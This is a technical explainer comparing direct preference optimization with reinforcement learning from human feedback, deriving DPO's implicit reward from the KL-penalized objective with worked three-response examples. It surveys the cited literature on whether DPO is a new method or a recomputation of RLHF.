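# Direct preference optimization and the missing reward model: a new method or the same one rewritten?

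## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works and what it commits a method to

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to do what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already did. RLHF first trains a separate network to predict which responses people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on that network. DPO omits the separate network and the reinforcement learning, and fits the language model to the judgments with a single classification loss. According to Lambert in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, developers used DPO or a variant of it in many popular models from October 2023 onward, including Zephyr-β, Tülu 2 and Llama 3 Instruct.

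Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO algebraically from the same goal and model of human choice as RLHF. Whether DPO is a new method or RLHF rewritten depends on what RLHF commits its user to.

### A policy, a reference model and a set of comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps a situation to a distribution over actions. RLHF treats the language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the complete response as a single action. This is a fairly simple kind of reinforcement learning. In a video game, each move changes what the player faces next, but in standard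 RLHF the response has no effect on the next prompt and receives a single reward as a whole, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the language model, usually taken just before preference training begins. It is the baseline for measuring how much more or less likely the trained policy has made a response.

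The data are comparisons, in which a labeler reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. Each leaves a record $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are noisy too. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues' (2022) labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and received detailed instructions.

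### The three stages

RLHF began outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, fitted a reward to their choices and trained agents on it. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a 774-million-parameter language model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to summarize Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and Ouyang and colleagues extended it to a wide range of instructions in OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The three stages used to train InstructGPT became the standard account of RLHF.

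The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Labelers write good answers to prompts (about 13,000 training prompts for InstructGPT), and the model trains to reproduce them by next-token prediction. This turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. RLHF then uses the fine-tuned model as both the starting point for the policy and the reference model.

In the second stage the developers fit the reward model. This is usually another language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt and response. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, so every prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. To get from pairs to numbers, the developers need an assumption about how a person's choice depends on the reward, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

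$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the chance that a person prefers the first response. The logistic function σ turns the gap between the two rewards into a probability: a gap of 0 gives a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently to minimize

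$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where the expectation is an average over the comparisons in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. When the chosen response scores 3 points above the rejected one, the pair adds about 0.05 to the loss. When it scores 3 points below, the pair adds about 3.05. The loss therefore pushes hard on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly and hardly at all on pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

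The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction, so the comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The derivation of DPO relies on this freedom. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. To test accuracy, they trained reward models on data from four-fifths of their labelers and tested them on the rest. The models correctly predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72% of the time and those of the others 70% of the time, which is close to the rate at which two labelers agree.

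The third stage trains the policy. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference model does, the penalty for that response is β times log 10, or about 2.3β. A large β therefore keeps the policy near the reference model, where it started, while a small β lets it move further away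 to increase its reward.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing the policy as it moves away from its starting point. The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied, when they could otherwise collapse into a single kind of answer. It also keeps them similar to the responses the reward model was trained on, because the model's scores mean little elsewhere. Ziegler and colleagues add another reason for tasks where labelers judged only style. In those tasks, the penalty was part of the task itself, because nothing else required the policy to stay coherent and on topic.

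The score depends on sampled words, and sampling a word is a discrete step, so the objective can't be maximized by simply differentiating the score with respect to the model's weights. Training therefore uses reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO has the current policy generate responses, then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better outcome than another learned network, the value function, predicted, and lowers the probability of tokens that led to a worse one. It also removes the incentive to move any token's probability far from its value when the batch was generated, so that no single batch can ruin the model.

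People label nothing during this stage. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used came without human answers or rankings, and the reward model supplied the scores. The results made the recipe famous. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the recipe is cumbersome, because a PPO run involves four networks (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function), commonly all large language models, and must generate new text throughout. By 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer process that Lambert calls post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

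### Five commitments

RLHF combines several separable commitments. Some are assumptions about people, one is a goal, and the rest are components the method needs in order to run.

1. **The comparisons come from a latent scalar reward, through the Bradley–Terry model.** Christiano and colleagues treat the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments". This is a stronger assumption than it may look. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, then under Bradley–Terry they must prefer A to C 88% of the time, because the gaps add up. A group whose majority preferences run in a circle does not fit at all. Practitioners hold the assumption loosely. Christiano and colleagues themselves modified it, supposing that one time in ten a person answers at random, since people go on making mistakes however large the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends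 reading Bradley–Terry as a local approximation, with no claim that human values are literally scalar.

2. **The goal is high reward close to the reference model.** Neither half is optional: without the penalty the target would be whatever response the reward model happens to score highest, however strange. But the reasons for the penalty are mixed. Keeping responses varied and on topic is part of what one wants from the policy. Keeping them where the reward model is reliable is a precaution against a fallible scorer, and a method with no separate scorer would have to defend that part of the penalty on other grounds.

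3. **The reward is estimated as an object separate from the policy.** Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made this the center of their research program: one process learns what to achieve, another learns how to achieve it. The separation allows a particular kind of diagnosis. They define a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward model and the reward that the trained agent seems, from its behavior, to be pursuing. One can look for such a gap only where there are two things to compare.

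4. **The policy learns from its own fresh outputs, scored by that object.** As the policy changes, so do the responses it trains on. The words "online" and "offline" cause some confusion here. Ziegler and colleagues ran an "offline" version of RLHF in which human labels came only from the original model's outputs, and an "online" version in which they kept collecting labels as the policy improved. Labelers preferred the online policy 71% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts, while on the style tasks the two did about equally well. In both versions, however, the policy practiced on responses it had just generated. The commitment concerns that practice. It does not require new human labels.

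5. **The reward model remains available to inspect and reuse.** Once trained, it can score any response from any source. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to choose among supervised models, and even to judge a contest between two of the authors over who could write the better prompt prefix for GPT-3. Lambert lists more routine uses, such as filtering training data or generating many answers and keeping the one with the top score. Leike and colleagues had larger hopes for it: if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for, and we can later train a more capable agent on the same reward.

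DPO trains no separate reward model, samples no new outputs from the policy during training, and leaves no standalone scorer to reuse. But Rafailov and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, with its latent reward, and they hold that DPO implicitly optimizes the same objective as RLHF, with the policy network doubling as the reward. Lambert also thinks that DPO is learning a reward model at its core, and that people often miss this.

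Whether direct preference optimization changes the method or only its computation depends on what the reward model and the sampling loop contribute to RLHF. They may be only a means of reaching the policy that is optimal under RLHF's objective, in which case they were never essential if a formula leads to the same policy. But they may also affect the result in ways the objective doesn't capture. A separate network might generalize to new responses differently from a policy, and a policy that never trains on its own outputs gets no correction for errors that don't appear in the dataset.

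Whether DPO is a new method or RLHF rewritten determines how much of what researchers know about RLHF also applies to DPO. For example, fitting one reward to many people's choices sets how much each person's preferences count, though nobody chose those weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that DPO inherits this problem because it only replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one. The inference is safe because it depends only on the latent reward, which DPO keeps. Faults and safeguards that arise from how RLHF samples and scores responses may not carry over.

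## How direct preference optimization writes the reward as a ratio of two models

The third stage of RLHF searches for the policy with the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model. In principle the search is unnecessary, because earlier work in reinforcement learning had already derived a short formula that gives the best policy exactly for any reward. The formula was hard to use because it contains a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy, and the sum then cancelled in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt.

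### The best policy for a given reward

Fix one prompt $x$. Both parts of the RLHF objective, the reward and the KL penalty, are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit inside a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns this into a minimization. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the log-ratio:

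$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model reweighted by reward, with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would be a KL divergence, and the best policy would simply copy it. But the reweighted probabilities don't add up to 1. The remedy is to divide them by their total, $Z(x)$, the normalizer or partition function:

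$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition the original objective equals

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the reward, β and the reference model, so the policy can't change it. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). Therefore, if the policy can be any distribution, the best one is $\pi^*$, and the maximum of the objective is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

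Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and that β is 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward $r$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reweighted, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}$ | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 |
| Optimal probability $\pi^*$ | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Log-ratio $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |

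The reweighted probabilities add up to $Z \approx 2.793$, and dividing them by that total gives $\pi^*$. The reference model has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty. A policy that always answered C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of $\log 5$, or about 1.61, leaving a net of 0.39, which is worse than no training. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.350 and a penalty of 0.323, for a net of 1.027, which equals $\log Z$.

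Raising β to 5 changes the optimal probabilities to about 0.429, 0.315 and 0.256, so the policy still produces A most often even though A has the lowest reward. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal policy's log-odds between two responses as the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β, so the response with the higher reward can still be less probable. At β = 0.1, the default Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO, the same formula gives C a probability of more than 99.99%.

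The exponential is steep even at β = 1. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that people prefer to a fixed reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. If the reference answer is already good, a person would notice little difference between the two. Yet their rewards differ by about 2.3, so the optimal policy multiplies the relative probability of the better one by 10. At β = 0.1 the factor would be about 10 billion. Wang and colleagues conclude that raw Bradley–Terry rewards make a poor goal, and they flatten high rewards before training on them. DPO targets the same $\pi^*$ as RLHF, so their criticism applies equally to both.

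### Why the normalizer was the obstacle

Z is easy to compute when there are only three possible responses. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over responses of every length.

Sampling is not a practical way to estimate the sum. The sum equals the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses drawn from the reference model, so one could draw some responses, score them and take the mean. But as Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) explain in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, the exponential inflates very high rewards so much that they dominate the average despite being rare, and a sample that misses them gives a useless estimate. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate needs about $10^{40}$ samples. The responses that matter most to the average then have rewards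 around ten standard deviations above the mean, and the reference model would produce one that good roughly once in $10^{23}$ tries.

PPO doesn't need to compute $\pi^*$, because it improves the policy a batch at a time. The normalizer still appears when Rafailov and colleagues rewrite PPO's objective, where $\beta\log Z(x)$ is a baseline, an amount to subtract from the reward of every response to a prompt. Subtracting it doesn't change the optimum, but leaving it out can make the gradient estimates noisy and training unstable. They say the value function, one of PPO's four networks, can supply this baseline but is hard to train well. Some earlier projects instead subtracted the score of a human-written answer, which amounts to estimating the normalizer from one sample.

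### Reading the reward off the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

For response C in the example, this is 0.973 + 1.027 = 2. The log-ratio is cheap to compute: run the response through both models and subtract one log-probability from the other. The normalizer is as intractable as before, but it is the same number for every response to the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, the normalizer drops out. If $\rho^*(y)$ stands for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

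$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho^*(y_1)-\beta\,\rho^*(y_2)\big)$$

The right-hand side contains no reward and no sum over responses. In the example, the log-ratios of C and A differ by 0.973 − (−1.027) = 2, and so do their rewards, so both give an 88% predicted chance that a person prefers C to A. On both scales, B scores 1 higher than A and C scores 1 higher than B, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response is 73% for each of these pairs.

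The normalizer $Z(x)$ cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt, because different prompts have different normalizers. It also cancels under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalizes Bradley–Terry to rankings of several responses, such as those InstructGPT's labelers produced, because every response in a ranking shares the same $Z(x)$.

A method that learns from single scored responses has no second response with which to cancel the normalizer. For that case, Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its quantile, the fraction of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If the scores are continuous, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the original rewards, so the normalizer is always $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. But computing the quantiles requires an explicit reward. Comparing two responses removes the normalizer without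 one, and RLHF datasets already contained such comparisons.

### The loss

So far $\pi^*$ has been the optimal policy for people's true reward, which nobody knows. Rafailov and colleagues put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place, where θ stands for the network's weights. Any such policy defines an implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

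and is itself the optimal policy for that reward. (Putting $\hat r_\theta$ into the formula for $\pi^*$ returns $\pi_\theta$.) What remains is to choose θ so that the implicit reward explains the comparisons, and for that DPO uses the loss that RLHF uses to fit its reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

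Written out in probabilities, the expression inside σ is

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

which is β times the amount by which the policy's log-odds for the chosen response over the rejected one exceed the reference model's.

After fitting the reward, RLHF needs another stage to find the policy that does best on it. DPO doesn't need this stage because the network trained with its loss is already that policy.

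The three-response example shows how the loss can recover $\pi^*$ from people's choices. Suppose a developer knows the reference probabilities but not the rewards, and observes that people choose B over A 73.1% of the time and C over A 88.1% of the time. With many judgments of a pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted rate equals the observed rate, so B's log-ratio must exceed A's by 1 and C's must exceed A's by 2. B must therefore be (0.3/0.5) × e, or 1.631 times as likely as A, and C must be (0.2/0.5) × e², or 2.956 times as likely as A. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so A gets 1/(1 + 1.631 + 2.956) = 0.179, B gets 0.292, and C gets 0.529. The developer has found the optimal policy without computing Z. In a language model, the output layer normalizes the probabilities by making those of the possible next tokens add up to 1 at every step.

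Each comparison requires four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which according to Lambert halves peak memory use. The core of the loss takes about four lines of code.

The loss contains no KL term, although its derivation began with one. Instead, β sets how much reward a given change in probability represents. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 1 requires the policy to shift the odds between two responses by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the reference model. Small changes per token can add up to this shift over a long response. For example, it is enough to make every token of a 100-token chosen response 5% more likely and every token of an equally long rejected response 5% less likely. With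 a larger β, a smaller change in probability produces the same reward gap, so the policy stays closer to the reference model.

### What each training step does

Training follows the gradient of the loss. Write $u$ for the expression inside σ, the margin by which the implicit reward of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one. The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), or σ(−u), and the frozen reference model adds nothing to the gradient of $u$. This gives

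$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The part in large brackets pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. Later, wrongly ranked pairs get the most weight, as they do when fitting a reward model. A pair ranked wrongly by 3 points has weight 0.95, and one ranked correctly by 3 points has weight 0.05. The reference model enters the gradient only through this weight, so it affects the size of the push on each pair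 but not the direction.

Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make the language model degenerate. This can happen because a log-probability has no lower limit, so an unweighted method can keep improving its objective by making rejected responses ever less likely, long after it has learned the preference. With the weight, the updates become small once the margin is wide.

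Chosen responses often don't become more likely during training. The loss depends only on the margin, so it falls even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert shows this in a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses drifted down.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that part of that decline is arithmetic. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own responses, equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This average is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. In the three-response example, it is −0.327 at the optimum. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before running DPO. The chosen responses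 are then typical of what the reference model produces, so their probability has to fall on average.

The DPO loss doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for responses A, B and C, and a single comparison in which B beats A. A policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has the same DPO loss as one with probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.93, because both make B 2.5 times as likely as A. Yet the second policy nearly always produces C, which nobody judged. Im and colleagues attribute the problem to the missing normalizer and add a penalty that holds the total probability of each compared pair near its starting value. But both policies are properly normalized, and each is optimal for some reward in which B beats A by the same amount.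 They differ in the reward they imply for C, about which the data contain no evidence. A separate reward model fitted to that one comparison would also have no evidence about C.

### Classes of equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't rule out any of the rewards that people might have. Without this result, the cancellation of $Z(x)$ would be of little use. Their proof starts by defining two rewards $r$ and $r'$ as equivalent if $r(x,y)-r'(x,y)=f(x)$ for some function $f$ of the prompt alone, so equivalent rewards can differ in level but not in scale. For the prompt in the example, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (5, 6, 7) are equivalent. The rewards (0, 2, 4) are not equivalent to either, because doubling the gaps raises the predicted preference for C over A from 88% to 98%.

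Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences (Lemma 1), since $f(x)$ cancels in every comparison. They also have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective (Lemma 2). For example, adding 5 to every reward multiplies each reweighted probability by $e^5$, about 148, and raises their total by the same factor, from 2.793 to about 414.6. The factor cancels when each probability is divided by the total, so $\pi^*$ is unchanged.

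Lemma 1 restates that, in every Bradley–Terry reward model, changing the level of the reward doesn't change the predicted preferences. The level is the only thing about the reward that unlimited comparisons would leave unknown. Lemma 2 shows that this doesn't matter for training, because the optimal policy doesn't depend on the level.

By Theorem 1, "under mild assumptions", every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for some policy π. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives a reward of this form. The new reward is still in the class because the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, and by the inverted formula it is the log-ratio for the optimal policy. For the rewards (0, 1, 2), subtracting 1.027 gives the log-ratios in the last row of the table.

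No class contains two such rewards. If the log-ratios of π and π′ differed by $f(x)$, then π′ would equal π multiplied by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so that factor must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be 0. The rewriting therefore picks a single member from each class, the one whose normalizer is 1:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=1$$

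This convention fixes the level of the reward, as the zero average does in InstructGPT, but it also makes the optimal policy easy to compute from the reward.

The mild assumptions, stated in the appendix to the DPO paper, are that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero and that β is positive. If the reference model gave some response zero probability, the penalty for ever producing it would be infinite, and no policy's probabilities could reflect how good that response is. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so the condition technically holds, though the probability of a particular good answer may be tiny. If β were zero, there would be no penalty, so the optimal policy would always produce the top-scoring response, and its probabilities would not show how much lower the others scored. The proof also relies on the formula for $\pi^*$,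 which assumes that the policy can be any distribution.

Given a reference model and a value of β, there is exactly one policy for each class of rewards. The subtitle of the DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this correspondence. It holds for every policy, good or bad, so even a model never trained on preferences has an implicit reward relative to some other model and is optimal for that reward. The theorem guarantees that some policy expresses the reward people actually have, but not that training on a finite set of comparisons will find that policy.

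Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues later extended the derivation to rewards for single tokens. The derivation above treats the whole response as one action, whereas PPO in practice works token by token. In their version, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The log-ratio for one token then equals that token's reward plus the change it makes to the value of the text, meaning the best penalized reward obtainable from that point on. When these changes are summed over a response, only the value of the bare prompt remains, which is the same for both responses and cancels as $Z(x)$ did. The equivalence classes become wider, because two token-level rewards are now equivalent if they differ by some function of the text including the token minus the same function of the text before it. Theorem 1 still holds for these classes.

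This lets us read the implicit reward word by word, even when people judged only whole responses. The same researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model changed mainly at the altered words. They present this as qualitative evidence, and it rests on a handful of examples.

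### Scores for different prompts

Implicit rewards can't be compared across prompts, because the convention that fixes their level omits a term that depends on the prompt. Take the three-response prompt, whose best response, C, has a true reward of 2, and a second prompt to which every response has a true reward of 10. The responses to the second prompt are all equally good, so the optimal policy equals the reference model and every implicit reward is 0. C has an implicit reward of 0.973, so pooling the scores would rank it above every response to the second prompt, although its true reward is far lower. The missing term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is 1.027 for the first prompt and 10 for the second. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which repeats the DPO derivation for another kind of generative model, describes the implicit reward as identified up to this prompt-dependent constant.

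Wang and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry reward models have the same limit in principle, since Lemma 1 applies to them too. But the level of a trained model's scores does carry some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled all the responses, selected the 30% that a reward model scored highest, and looked up the human ratings of that set. Then they repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the reward model's average score on twelve other responses to the same prompt. The subtraction preserves the ranking within each prompt but removes most of the information in the scores about differences between prompts. For all six reward models in the main test, it lowered the human ratings of the selected set, by 0.07 to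 0.33 points. The largest drop came from a model trained only on pairwise comparisons, where nothing in the loss controls the level. Presumably a network that scores every prompt with the same weights learns some features of good answers that apply across prompts.

An implicit reward has less room for this because its normalizer must be 1, which fixes its level for every prompt. The adjustment is much like the one in that experiment. It subtracts β times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, which for large β approaches their plain average reward. The *Poolwise* result is only indirect evidence about DPO, since the subtracted averages came from responses by other models and the scores came from explicit reward models. By Lemma 2, the lost information doesn't affect the optimal policy, but it could matter to a developer who wants to use the implicit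 reward to filter a dataset that spans many prompts.

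## The view that only the computation changes

On one view, this derivation shows that DPO is RLHF with a shorter calculation. Rafailov and colleagues write that the RLHF objective "can be optimized exactly with a simple binary cross-entropy objective", which is DPO's classification loss. The reward is still there, because "the policy network represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward".

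Lambert has taken the same view since at least December 2023, when researchers were disputing whether preference training needed reinforcement learning. Some complained that DPO wasn't RLHF, and he replied in *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that RLHF was already further from traditional reinforcement learning than DPO was from RLHF. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DPO "does not make reward modeling disappear completely", because the log-ratio serves the same function as the reward model.

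On this view, DPO keeps two of RLHF's five commitments unchanged. It assumes that people's choices come from a latent reward through the Bradley–Terry model, and it seeks high reward while staying close to the reference model. It also still estimates the reward with the same loss, but in the policy's weights instead of a separate network's. RLHF trains on fresh outputs only to reach the optimal policy, and DPO can skip this step because it has a formula for that policy.

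If the view is right, findings about reward models should carry over to DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), for example, analyzes what happens when developers correct a reward model for one bias at a time. The analysis assumes a reward that exists before the policy trains on it, but DPO's implicit reward exists only after training. The paper extends the analysis to DPO by treating the implicit reward as the one the policy was optimizing, since every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward.

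### Why the detour should add nothing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give the most complete argument for the view in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, although they go on to ask why results in practice don't match it. They start from the fact that a reward model gets its evidence about people's preferences from the comparisons. When the policy later generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and no person judges them. By the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any. Training a reward model and using it to score fresh samples can therefore at best preserve the information in the comparisons.

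Their theorems build on a familiar property of maximum likelihood, the practice of choosing the model under which the recorded data are most probable. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 throws. Someone who estimates the probability of heads gets 0.7, and someone who estimates the log-odds gets 0.847, which converts back to a probability of 0.7. The results agree because both people searched the same set of possible coins with the same data. Statisticians say that maximum likelihood is invariant to reparameterization. Rewards and policies are likewise two ways of writing down a model of people's choices.

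The simpler theorem (Theorem 2.2) leaves out the reference model, so the reinforcement learning stage maximizes reward plus entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over responses. Any policy π defines a reward, $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The proof assumes that the separate reward network can express exactly the rewards of this form, and it has three steps.

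1. RLHF fits a reward $\hat r$ to the comparisons, and the direct method fits a policy $\hat\pi$. Both minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so if the best fit is unique, $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$.
2. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution proportional to $e^{r}$. This is the argument that produced $\pi^*$, with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model.
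3. For the fitted reward, $e^{\hat r}=e^{\log\hat\pi}=\hat\pi$. This is already a probability distribution, and the network can express it, so the smallest divergence is zero and reinforcement learning returns $\hat\pi$.

The second stage of RLHF converts the reward back into the policy that direct fitting had found in one step.

With the reference model restored, RLHF and DPO have the same solution (Theorem 2.3). In the three-response example, fitting the preferences without a reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The logarithms of these probabilities are 1 apart, as the true rewards are. If RLHF uses these logarithms as its reward, its best policy is each probability times the response's reference probability (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), rescaled so that the results add up to 1. That gives 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, which is the policy DPO finds.

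The theorems need the following assumptions:

- The reward models and the policies express the same functions. Swamy and colleagues call this the most critical assumption. Standard practice looks close to it, since the two networks usually differ only in their last layer. But a shared architecture doesn't guarantee that they can express the same functions.
- Both methods fit the same comparisons with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. People don't have to obey the Bradley–Terry model for the two solutions to match. If it is wrong, both methods make the same mistake.
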